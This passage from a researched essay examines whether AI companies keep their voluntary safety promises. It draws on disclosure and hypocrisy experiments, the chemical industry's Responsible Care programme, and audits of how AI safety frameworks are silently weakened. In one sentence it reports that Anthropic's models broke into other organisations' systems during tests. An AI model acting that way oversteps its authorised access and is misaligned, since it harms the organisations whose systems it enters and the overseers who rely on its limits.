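Advisers inflated their suggestions more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. Estimators discounted the advice, but not enough, and their errors grew by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, a large effect for a one-line note. The changes in pay were just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, while others may have felt freer to mislead someone who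 had been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

The coin jars were a flawed test because almost everyone underestimated them, so inflated advice was sometimes accidentally closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it became less accurate. A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses near the campus, which averaged about $190,000. Advisers and estimators stayed in the same pairs for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers whose interests matched the estimator's suggested about $204,500 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who disclosed it suggested $255,394. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to improve their guesses, but Cain reports that disclosure affected pay in much the same way as before.

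Other studies had more encouraging results. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners received feedback and advisers could build a reputation, and Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, attribute the difference to deniability. Koch and Schmidt told their advisers the true value within a very narrow range, so much of the biased advice was plainly a lie, and the feedback exposed it. In Church and Kuang's experiment, listeners who chose to punish a bad adviser always succeeded. Cain and Banker consider both set-ups unrealistic because biased experts usually believe what they say.

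Cain has earlier work to defend, and people sometimes catch a lying adviser. The two sets of results are compatible if disclosure restrains advisers whom listeners can check and punish, but makes other advisers less restrained. Most claims about AI safety are hard to check, so a company that warns of catastrophe and then calls its safeguards adequate has at least as much room to mislead as the advisers in the coin-jar experiment.

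In six experiments, Sah and Feiler (2020) found a "disclosure penalty" for honest advisers: people thought less of those who disclosed a conflict of interest, even when their advice was good. This is compatible with the courtroom studies because Williams and colleagues compared confession with exposure by an opponent, whereas Sah and Feiler compared disclosure with silence. A company does better to speak first if it expects to be found out, but may do better to say nothing if it doesn't. Watchdogs who make exposure more likely therefore also make voluntary admissions more likely, including admissions that soften the criticism.

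### Condemning a fault and then committing it

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand, then at Yale, argue that people dislike hypocrites because they gain a good reputation they have not earned, since condemning a fault implies that one does not have it. In the first of five studies, 619 people read stories about misconduct such as cheating in an exam or taking performance-enhancing drugs. They thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only if they did not know how that character behaved. In the next study, condemning the behaviour did more for a character's reputation than saying "I don't do that", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. By the same logic, a chief executive who warns that careless companies could cause a disaster may gain more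 trust than one who says that their own company is careful.

The third study tested how people judge hypocrites and liars once the truth is known. Its 451 subjects read about characters who, for instance, downloaded music illegally after condemning the practice, after denying that they did it, or after saying nothing. They rated each character on sliding scales for honesty, likeability and similar qualities. Hypocrites averaged 32, liars 36 and silent offenders 45. A later replication with 338 people produced averages of 35, 36 and 47. The gap between liars and silent offenders was about 0.6 of a standard deviation in both samples. The gap between hypocrites and liars was small in the original (0.26 of a standard deviation) and indistinguishable from chance in the replication, which was too small to show whether the gap is real. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that hypocrisy makes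 an offence look worse, but less safe to conclude that people judge hypocrites more harshly than liars.

In the fourth study, some characters condemned a practice while admitting that they sometimes engaged in it. Readers judged these "honest hypocrites" no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. The admission removed the extra penalty for hypocrisy, but readers still blamed the characters for what they had done. In the fifth study, hypocrites confessed to a different but equally serious fault, and readers did not forgive the hypocrisy.

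This limit matters for AI companies because their most prominent admissions are about the technology. A safety framework creates the impression that the company will run certain tests before each release, and saying that AI could cause extinction does not cancel that impression. To cancel it, the company would have to say that it might skip the tests. Anthropic came closer when it told investors that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safeguards, but it was describing what might go wrong rather than saying that it might break a rule.

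Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate Hypocrisy*, gave people a firm's statement of its social responsibility policy along with news of conduct that contradicted it. The firm seemed more hypocritical when the statement came before the news than when it came after. Changing how abstract the statement was reduced the effect, as did "inoculation", preparing people in advance for information that conflicts with the firm's claims. Risk factors in a share offering may work as inoculation, even if the lawyers don't intend it, because a reader who has been told to expect failures will be less likely to feel deceived by one.

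A good reputation seems to make people react more harshly to hypocrisy. *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* reports six studies in which credible firms were more exposed to backlash when news reports contradicted their claims about corporate social responsibility. Dong et al. (2021) found that people judge hypocrisy more harshly in highly competent individuals, even if their competence lies in an unrelated field, because it looks intentional. Both findings suggest that a frontier AI developer known for brilliant engineers and a serious attitude to safety would face a stronger backlash if it appeared hypocritical.

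Stories about strangers cannot show whether people act on such feelings. *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019) partly fills this gap with two experiments and ten years of data on 3,308 firms. It reports that consumers buy less from companies that falsely claim to be responsible. The firm data are better evidence of behaviour than a rating scale, though firms that get caught probably differ from the rest in other ways.

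### When a company has both promised and confessed

In these experiments, admitting a past fault lowers the blame for it, while making a promise raises the blame for breaking it later. AI companies do both, sometimes over the same issue. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready, which should make people angrier when it carries on without them. But it also announced that it was withdrawing the promise and explained why, which should make them less angry.

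None of these studies measures which effect is larger. The experiment with the Canadian students comes closest, because the politician in their story had publicly opposed corruption before taking the money. Explaining the confession still improved the students' opinion of the politician. But every student read about the same anti-corruption stance, so the experiment cannot show how much the stance had hurt that opinion to begin with. A better test would vary both whether readers saw a promise and whether they heard of the breach from the company or from a critic.

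The answer may also depend on what the company wants from its audience. Frontier developers ask governments to set rules and criticise one another's safety practices, which requires some moral authority as well as goodwill. *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame* (Ghezae, Yang and Yu, 2025) reports five studies of this kind of authority, with 1,316 Americans. In one story, a chef ignores a customer's request for less salt and is blamed by a colleague who has either made the same careless mistake or taken care to avoid it. Subjects gave low standing to blamers who had behaved badly themselves, and generally expected their criticism to be less effective. Acknowledging the past wrong and feeling guilty about it restored the blamers' standing only "modestly". Jordan and colleagues found that an admission wiped out the whole penalty for hypocrisy, but they measured how much people liked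 and trusted the character, which seems easier to restore than the standing to criticise others.

### Extinction warnings and concern about present harms

Some critics fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and so benefits the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments on 10,800 people recruited online, with samples balanced for gender and political ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

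In each experiment, one group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Subjects then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. A dash means the article does not report that rating for that experiment.

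| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people, the other rows would show falls, but only one does. In May, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). In the larger June experiment, the estimate was slightly positive. The increase in perceived capability to cause immediate harm was significant in February but not, after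 correction, in June. On a separate ten-point scale in June, even the effect on existential harm was not significant after correction.

In the June experiment, people in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but rated the potential impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi are right that these results do not consistently support the distraction hypothesis. When the University of Zurich announced the study, Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than the article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

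The experiments varied what the headlines warned of but not who gave the warning, so they cannot show whether readers who see OpenAI warn of extinction come to trust the company more or want it regulated more. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded support for a petition and, in the second experiment, for AI policies, but the published analysis focuses on the three kinds of rating.

A warning that raises concern may still fail to make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of them at the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. In their tests, messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more. If they are right, an executive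 who talks about extinction runs little risk of rousing the public. Companies are less forthcoming about subjects closer to those that would rouse people, as OpenAI was when it denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death.

Distraction could also happen in institutions without showing up in anyone's opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as human-like, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result. The review accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as evidence of what happens to research funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms out of view.

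Legislators and funders differ from survey subjects in ways that could push the result in either direction. They may know the companies well enough to recognise a strategic confession, in which case Dolnik and colleagues' work suggests it should fail. They may also depend on those companies for information and deal with the same executives regularly. Most importantly, a survey subject can report being very worried about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to leave something out.

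## What voluntary promises achieved in other hazardous industries

Experiments can show what people think of a company that makes a promise, but not whether the company keeps it. The best evidence on that comes from the American chemical industry, where some companies promised in 1989 to pollute less and run safer plants. The government was already recording each plant's toxic emissions, so researchers could compare these companies with those that made no promise.

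### What the chemical companies promised

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. A careful company therefore suffered when a careless one had an accident, and could do little about it alone. The companies also expected stricter laws, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

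In October 1989 members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, ratified a programme called Responsible Care, which became a condition of membership. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Among American trade associations, Nash finds such codes only in industries that citizens and government think lack self-control, cannot be trusted or are inherently unsafe. Frontier AI developers describe their own industry as something close to inherently unsafe.

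Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. One principle was to tell officials, employees, customers and the public promptly about chemical hazards. By then DuPont had kept its findings on the chemical C8 to itself for years. King and Lenox name it as a company with so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it gained by joining whatever others did. The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently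 ignored the programme, but at the time of the study it had never done so.

### Emissions after the promise

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public record of the emissions that American plants must report every year if they handle large enough quantities of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The other firms' plants were the comparison group.

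King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, since a pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They worked out what a plant would normally emit given its size, its branch of the industry and the year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure. They counted a firm as improving if its plants' average score fell.

Members were dirtier than their competitors to begin with, and on this measure they improved more slowly. The gap was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation in the yearly change. After 1990, non-members' yearly emissions cuts grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have worked mainly on the companies outside it, by drawing critics' attention to them. If so, promises by some companies can increase the pressure on those that make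 none.

The members' own progress would not have revealed any of this. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in the period, and Lenox credited public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, analyses another data set, in which members' toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, against 2.6% for other companies. But the members' plants were dirtier, and dirty plants tend to improve faster whatever their owners have signed, partly because they have not yet made the cheap improvements, so a fair comparison has to allow for the starting point.

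### Which companies choose to promise

A study of a voluntary programme also has to account for self-selection, because companies chose whether to join. Nobody can tell in advance which way this will bias the results. Companies in trouble might join for advice or to deflect criticism, so members could look bad even if the programme helped them. A useless programme could also look effective if its members had already planned to clean up and joined because the promise required nothing extra.

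King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms by adding fixed effects to their analysis. This let them test whether a firm's rate of improvement changed when it joined or left. Members still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left in those years, so there was little data for this test. King and Lenox concluded that they had no evidence of a benefit and should be cautious about claiming harm.

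Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought the earlier study was weak on this point. King and Lenox had also estimated plant size using the yearly change in output that companies report to the inventory, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger distrusted because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Their own estimate used instruments, which are facts that make a company more likely to join but have no separate effect on pollution at the plant under study. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That makes joining Responsible Care cheaper for Dow as a whole, so its Louisiana plant comes under the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. For companies with only one plant, they used other instruments, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

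The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not help it in Louisiana, which is doubtful because companies share techniques between plants. But if the assumption is wrong in this example, the programme would look better than it was, so the error could not explain a bad result.

In the draft, which covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, a plain comparison put members' pollution per employee well above that of other companies. The correction, made with the instruments, removed most of the gap, and the rest was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 2% less pollution than comparable plants to 12% more. The version published in a journal in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, during a period when the average plant cut its pollution by 4% a year. Because the estimate changed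 so much between versions, it is a poor guide to how much harm the programme did, if any. Neither version found that the programme reduced emissions on average, and King and Lenox had not found that either.

Companies fill in the inventory themselves, and King and Lenox note that members may have looked dirtier at the start simply because they reported more carefully than companies that overlooked some of their emissions. Similarly, an AI company that records every incident would look less safe than one that records only a few of its incidents.

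### The promise that seems to have worked

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended that oil drillers set up a programme modelled on Responsible Care, although nobody had yet tested whether Responsible Care prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) ran the first test in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, using data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They found 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, which companies must report to the federal workplace-safety regulator.

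Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year for every 100 plants, against 1.12 at other plants. To separate the effect of the programme from the kind of company that joined it, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again used an instrument, which they explain in a slide presentation, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* Federal law forces companies to cut certain hazardous air pollutants. A company that emits a lot of these has to clean up anyway, so following Responsible Care's pollution code costs it little extra and it has less reason to stay out. The law should not affect accidents directly, because the equipment that burns off or absorbs the fumes does not stop a tank from exploding. The table gives their estimates for members' plants.

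| Accidents a year per 100 members' plants | Estimated without the programme | Estimated with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Chemical-process accidents and those involving breaches related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

Responsible Care probably did prevent some accidents, but the estimated 69% fall in all serious accidents is likely to be too high. The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest in common use, and the difference for fatal accidents is not significant even at that level. The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, yet their estimated rate without the programme is higher than the rate for all accidents, which is impossible. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated each row separately, and with so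 few accidents the figures are rough. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large.

The same promise, made by the same companies, worked for accidents but failed for pollution. The trade association's sanctions cannot explain the difference, because it imposed none for either. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to the companies' own interest. An accident brings liability and higher insurance costs, and managers can prevent many accidents cheaply by attending to safety. Responsible Care made them do so, because chief executives had to sign the annual reports and answer to other chief executives at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often meant rebuilding part of a plant, and several of the chemicals in the inventory were unregulated, so a company that cut them might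 save nothing.

The American nuclear industry had a stronger arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident, it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the political scientist Joseph Rees considers highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. According to King and Lenox's summary of his work, the institute twice passed its own assessment of a member to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". There were also fewer companies to watch, and they hardly competed with one another. Rees's work is a case study without a comparison group, so it is weaker evidence of effectiveness than the accident statistics for Responsible Care, but it shows more clearly why a member would comply.

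### Adding outside auditors

King and Lenox had recommended checks by "informed outsiders". The programme already had a voluntary peer review, introduced in 1996, but Vidovic and colleagues explain that it looked at whether a company had suitable systems and did not report legal breaches or emission levels. In 2002 the association announced a new management system with compulsory certification by independent auditors. The Duke Chronicle reported that when Lenox presented further research on the programme that year, the industry answered that it had already replaced the old codes. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

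Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete it by the end of 2007. Auditors visited headquarters and plants to check that each company had a working system for setting goals and reviewing its progress. They did not require any particular level of emissions.

In the published version of their study (2019), Vidovic and colleagues compared how emissions changed after 2005 at members' plants and at other chemical plants. Across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, certification, the reform critics had asked for, had no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on their number or severity.

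One possible reason is that growing regulation left less for auditors to add. Regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. These results also do not prove that outside audits are useless. Responsible Care modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which plants certified under that standard cut their pollution more than others did. A third study found no link between certification and lower emissions.

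### Pressure from inspectors and from the public

In this literature, regulators do better than auditors at getting companies to keep their promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had formally committed to policing their own compliance. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

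The finding about threats is consistent with King and Lenox's call for sanctions, because they meant penalties for breaking a promise, whereas Short and Toffel studied threats made before the promise. A company that promises to police itself under threat from a regulator may mostly want the regulator to go away. Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing can draw on a company's own sense of obligation but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

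Public pressure is less predictable, because a company can answer it with words. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) found that companies facing activists' calls for a consumer boycott responded with more "prosocial claims", public statements of their good values and good works. Companies with good reputations also increased their charitable giving by up to 30%, according to Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving*. McDonnell's explanation was that a good reputation is a valuable asset, which companies defend when it is threatened. But a company can donate more without changing the conduct that led to the boycott.

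If criticism leads companies to make promises, the companies with the most promises may be the ones that critics have attacked most. Comparing them with companies that have made fewer promises then has the same selection problem as Responsible Care. A watchdog that receives a new pledge in response to a complaint should first check whether the pledge covers the same subject.

### How far the chemical evidence applies to AI

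King and Lenox warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". AI is one of them, at least for catastrophic risks. King and Lenox could use the Toxic Release Inventory, which began in 1987, before Responsible Care existed, and companies could not choose what it measured. Nobody can keep a similar yearly count of the disaster that frontier developers promise to prevent. A year without one doesn't show that a company was careful, because a careless company could also have avoided it by luck.

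Even ordinary accidents were hard to study. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 23,780 annual observations of individual plants, and their estimates were still rough. It would take almost 2,000 years to collect as many annual observations of the twelve companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues examined.

There are also hardly any other companies to compare the AI signatories with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study Responsible Care partly because many chemical companies stayed out of it. In other concentrated industries, they note, almost all firms usually join such a programme at the same time. Sixteen AI companies made the Seoul commitments together, so if the industry became safer afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether the commitments were the reason.

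Watchdogs can count smaller incidents, such as the times Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. But as long as companies decide what to look for and disclose, a low count may mean only that a company did not look hard. An inventory of AI incidents would need a legal duty to report and the same definitions for everyone, as the chemical inventory had.

For now, a watchdog can check procedures, such as whether a company ran its promised tests, much more easily than it can check results. The certification studies are discouraging because auditors confirmed that management systems were in place, yet those systems did not reduce emissions. Researchers discovered this only because they had emissions data, and watchdogs have no comparable data for AI.

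AI companies' promises are better than the chemical codes in one respect. The if-then rule in a good safety framework is still a rule about procedure, but it specifies how much is enough. The pollution code never did, so a company could satisfy it with something as minor as saving office paper.

The accident study suggests that companies keep promises best when breaking them is expensive for the company. Some AI harms are expensive for the company because the victims or their families can sue, as Adam Raine's parents did. But Anthropic has told investors that the losses from a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so once losses pass that amount, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. Relative to the damage, its financial interest in keeping its promises is therefore weakest for the most important ones, those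 meant to prevent catastrophe.

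## Audits of what AI companies have promised in writing

Watchdogs have AI companies' written promises to work from, though AI has no equivalent of the public registers that record industrial emissions. The safety frameworks alone run to more than a hundred pages. Since 2025, several groups have audited such documents by dividing them into small parts and applying the same written rules to each. The method is cheap, needs no cooperation from the companies and lets other people check the results.

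### Looking for evidence of kept promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Eight more companies joined the first seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The wording often left it unclear what a company had to do to meet a commitment, so the researchers turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original words where they could. The commitment on societal risks, for instance, became four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams and whether it takes steps to protect children.

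The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 questions. For each question, they looked for documents that the company had published by the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and awarded a point if they found enough evidence. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17%. Across the three questions on this, the 16 companies earned about eight of a possible 48 points, and eleven companies earned none. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so those eleven may still have protected their weights. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything about what they had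 done. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would satisfy them, suit each company's role in the industry, and require companies to report publicly on what they did, perhaps after six months. They also want those reports to explain what a company changed because of its promise. A company could earn points for safety research, or for paying outsiders to report flaws, even if it would have done so anyway.

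### Scoring what the frameworks contain

SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, rates the content of safety frameworks, so a company cannot score well by promising little. For SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues divided 65 criteria into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is responsible for decisions. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for an exemplary treatment, with "we will" scoring higher than "we may consider".

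Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI on 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues adapted their demanding standard from established industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they call it aspirational. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion. A company would struggle to dismiss any one of those practices as unrealistic, because a competitor has already put it in writing. It could still argue that adopting all of them would cost too much.

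Stelling and colleagues also found that vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for setting numerical danger thresholds. Several frameworks refer to "meaningful uplift", the extra help a model gives someone who wants to do harm, without explaining how much help is meaningful. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. Google DeepMind wrote that its safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough, "may be updated if deemed necessary", a statement the company could not breach whether or not it updated them.

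Naver, a South Korean company, scored only 10% overall, but its framework included an evaluation schedule that an outsider could largely have checked. It aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Naver replaced that schedule in July 2026 with assessments before and after launch, according to Zhu's records.

SaferAI's scores have their own weaknesses. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, another scored the fourth, and two colleagues reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. The published figures therefore do not show how closely independent readers would agree. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers scored only documents and assumed that each text was accurate, so a careful company with thin documents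 would score badly. Readers can easily miss that the scores do not measure what companies do in practice. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), reporting on an earlier round of the ratings, explained that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in exemplary fashion. SaferAI's own description of its scale uses similar language.

Companies without a framework get no score. Stelling and colleagues list six that had promised to publish one but had not, including Mistral, the leading French developer. A tracker that starts from the list of companies that made the promise includes such cases. In February 2025, when the frameworks promised at Seoul were due, The Midas Project (2025) checked all sixteen original signatories and found that most had not met every part of the commitment.

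### Following a promise from one version to the next

Companies revise their frameworks, and a score applies only to the version the auditors read. SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic, for example, describes a policy the company replaced in February 2026. Expert readers sometimes notice what a new version leaves out. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular purpose). "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). Zhu later confirmed that the company's twelve-item list of changes did not mention the new provision on such models.

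The Midas Project does this kind of reading routinely. Its AI Policy Watchtower logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Gallagher explains that the project also questions the companies and distinguishes between evading a rule, ignoring it and changing it. Asking the company is better than reading alone because the reply may clear the company or give the project another statement to check. But a log of edits cannot show what share of its changes a company announces, since nobody has counted the rest.

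Zhu made that count in the study of silent revision mentioned earlier. Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Each had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document, or appeared for the first time. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company (for example, replacing "will" with "may"), what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. Changes such as renumbering a section did not count as material.

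The next step was to read the company's own account of the revision, usually a list of changes or an announcement, and ask whether someone who read only that would know about each change. Zhu called some changes partially announced. Microsoft, for example, used to promise a discussion every six months about improving its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve. Its list of changes includes "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", from which readers can learn that the schedule changed but not that it became slower. OpenAI made a silent change, one it did not mention at all, when it dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models and kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation.

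Zhu calculates two versions of the silent revision rate, depending on how partially announced changes count:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose a developer makes 12 material changes. Its announcement clearly identifies five, mentions the subject of four without saying what changed, and omits three. The strict rate is (3 + 4) ÷ 12, or 58%, and the lenient rate is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. If one of the omitted changes deleted a sentence promising three different tests, and the auditor counts each test separately, there are 14 changes, five of them omitted. The strict rate rises to 64% and the lenient rate to 36%, although the developer has done nothing different. Zhu therefore repeated the actual calculation by section instead of by commitment, which lowered the strict rate reported below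 from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%.

Companies had published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. These contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) counted as silent under the strict standard and 118 (30%) under the lenient one.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Words in the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 4,710 |
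| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 14,274 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 1,971 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 863 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 358 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 1,353 |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 291 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 2,139 |

Longer explanations did not reliably cover a larger share of the changes. Anthropic explained its version 3.0 in over 14,000 words, yet by the strict standard it left two-thirds of the changes unmentioned. Google DeepMind had the lowest rate of unmentioned changes by that standard, with an explanation of 358 words. Companies that listed more separate items tended to mention a larger share of their changes, although eight revisions are too few to be sure.

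The surest remedy is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu excluded these five from the pooled rate because a redline marks every edit, but traced one as a check. The redline showed all five material changes in that revision, while the written summaries published with it omitted two. Readers of a redline must still work out which edits matter.

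The pooled rate also leaves out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. xAI has no silent revision rate for the same reason, so comparing companies by that rate misses its failure to explain its changes. Zhu found 88 material changes in the four revisions, and counting them all as silent would raise the strict rate from 64% to about 71%.

Watchdogs need to keep their own copies of these documents because companies sometimes replace or withdraw them. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without changing its version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta deleted "most advanced" and "match or" from the sentence defining what its framework covers. The framework had covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, and afterwards it covered only models that exceed them. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier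 versions of its legal compliance framework, so nobody can check its published list of changes against them.

### Which changes companies leave vague

When companies altered an existing commitment, they usually loosened it. Of 306 such changes across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. This figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's latest revision. If these are included, the 230 make up just under half of all material changes. It is less clear that the frameworks as a whole have become weaker, because that depends on how much the new commitments are worth.

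On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If the changes were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. They are not independent, because one company account covers all the changes in a revision. Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, though four of those contained four or fewer strengthenings.

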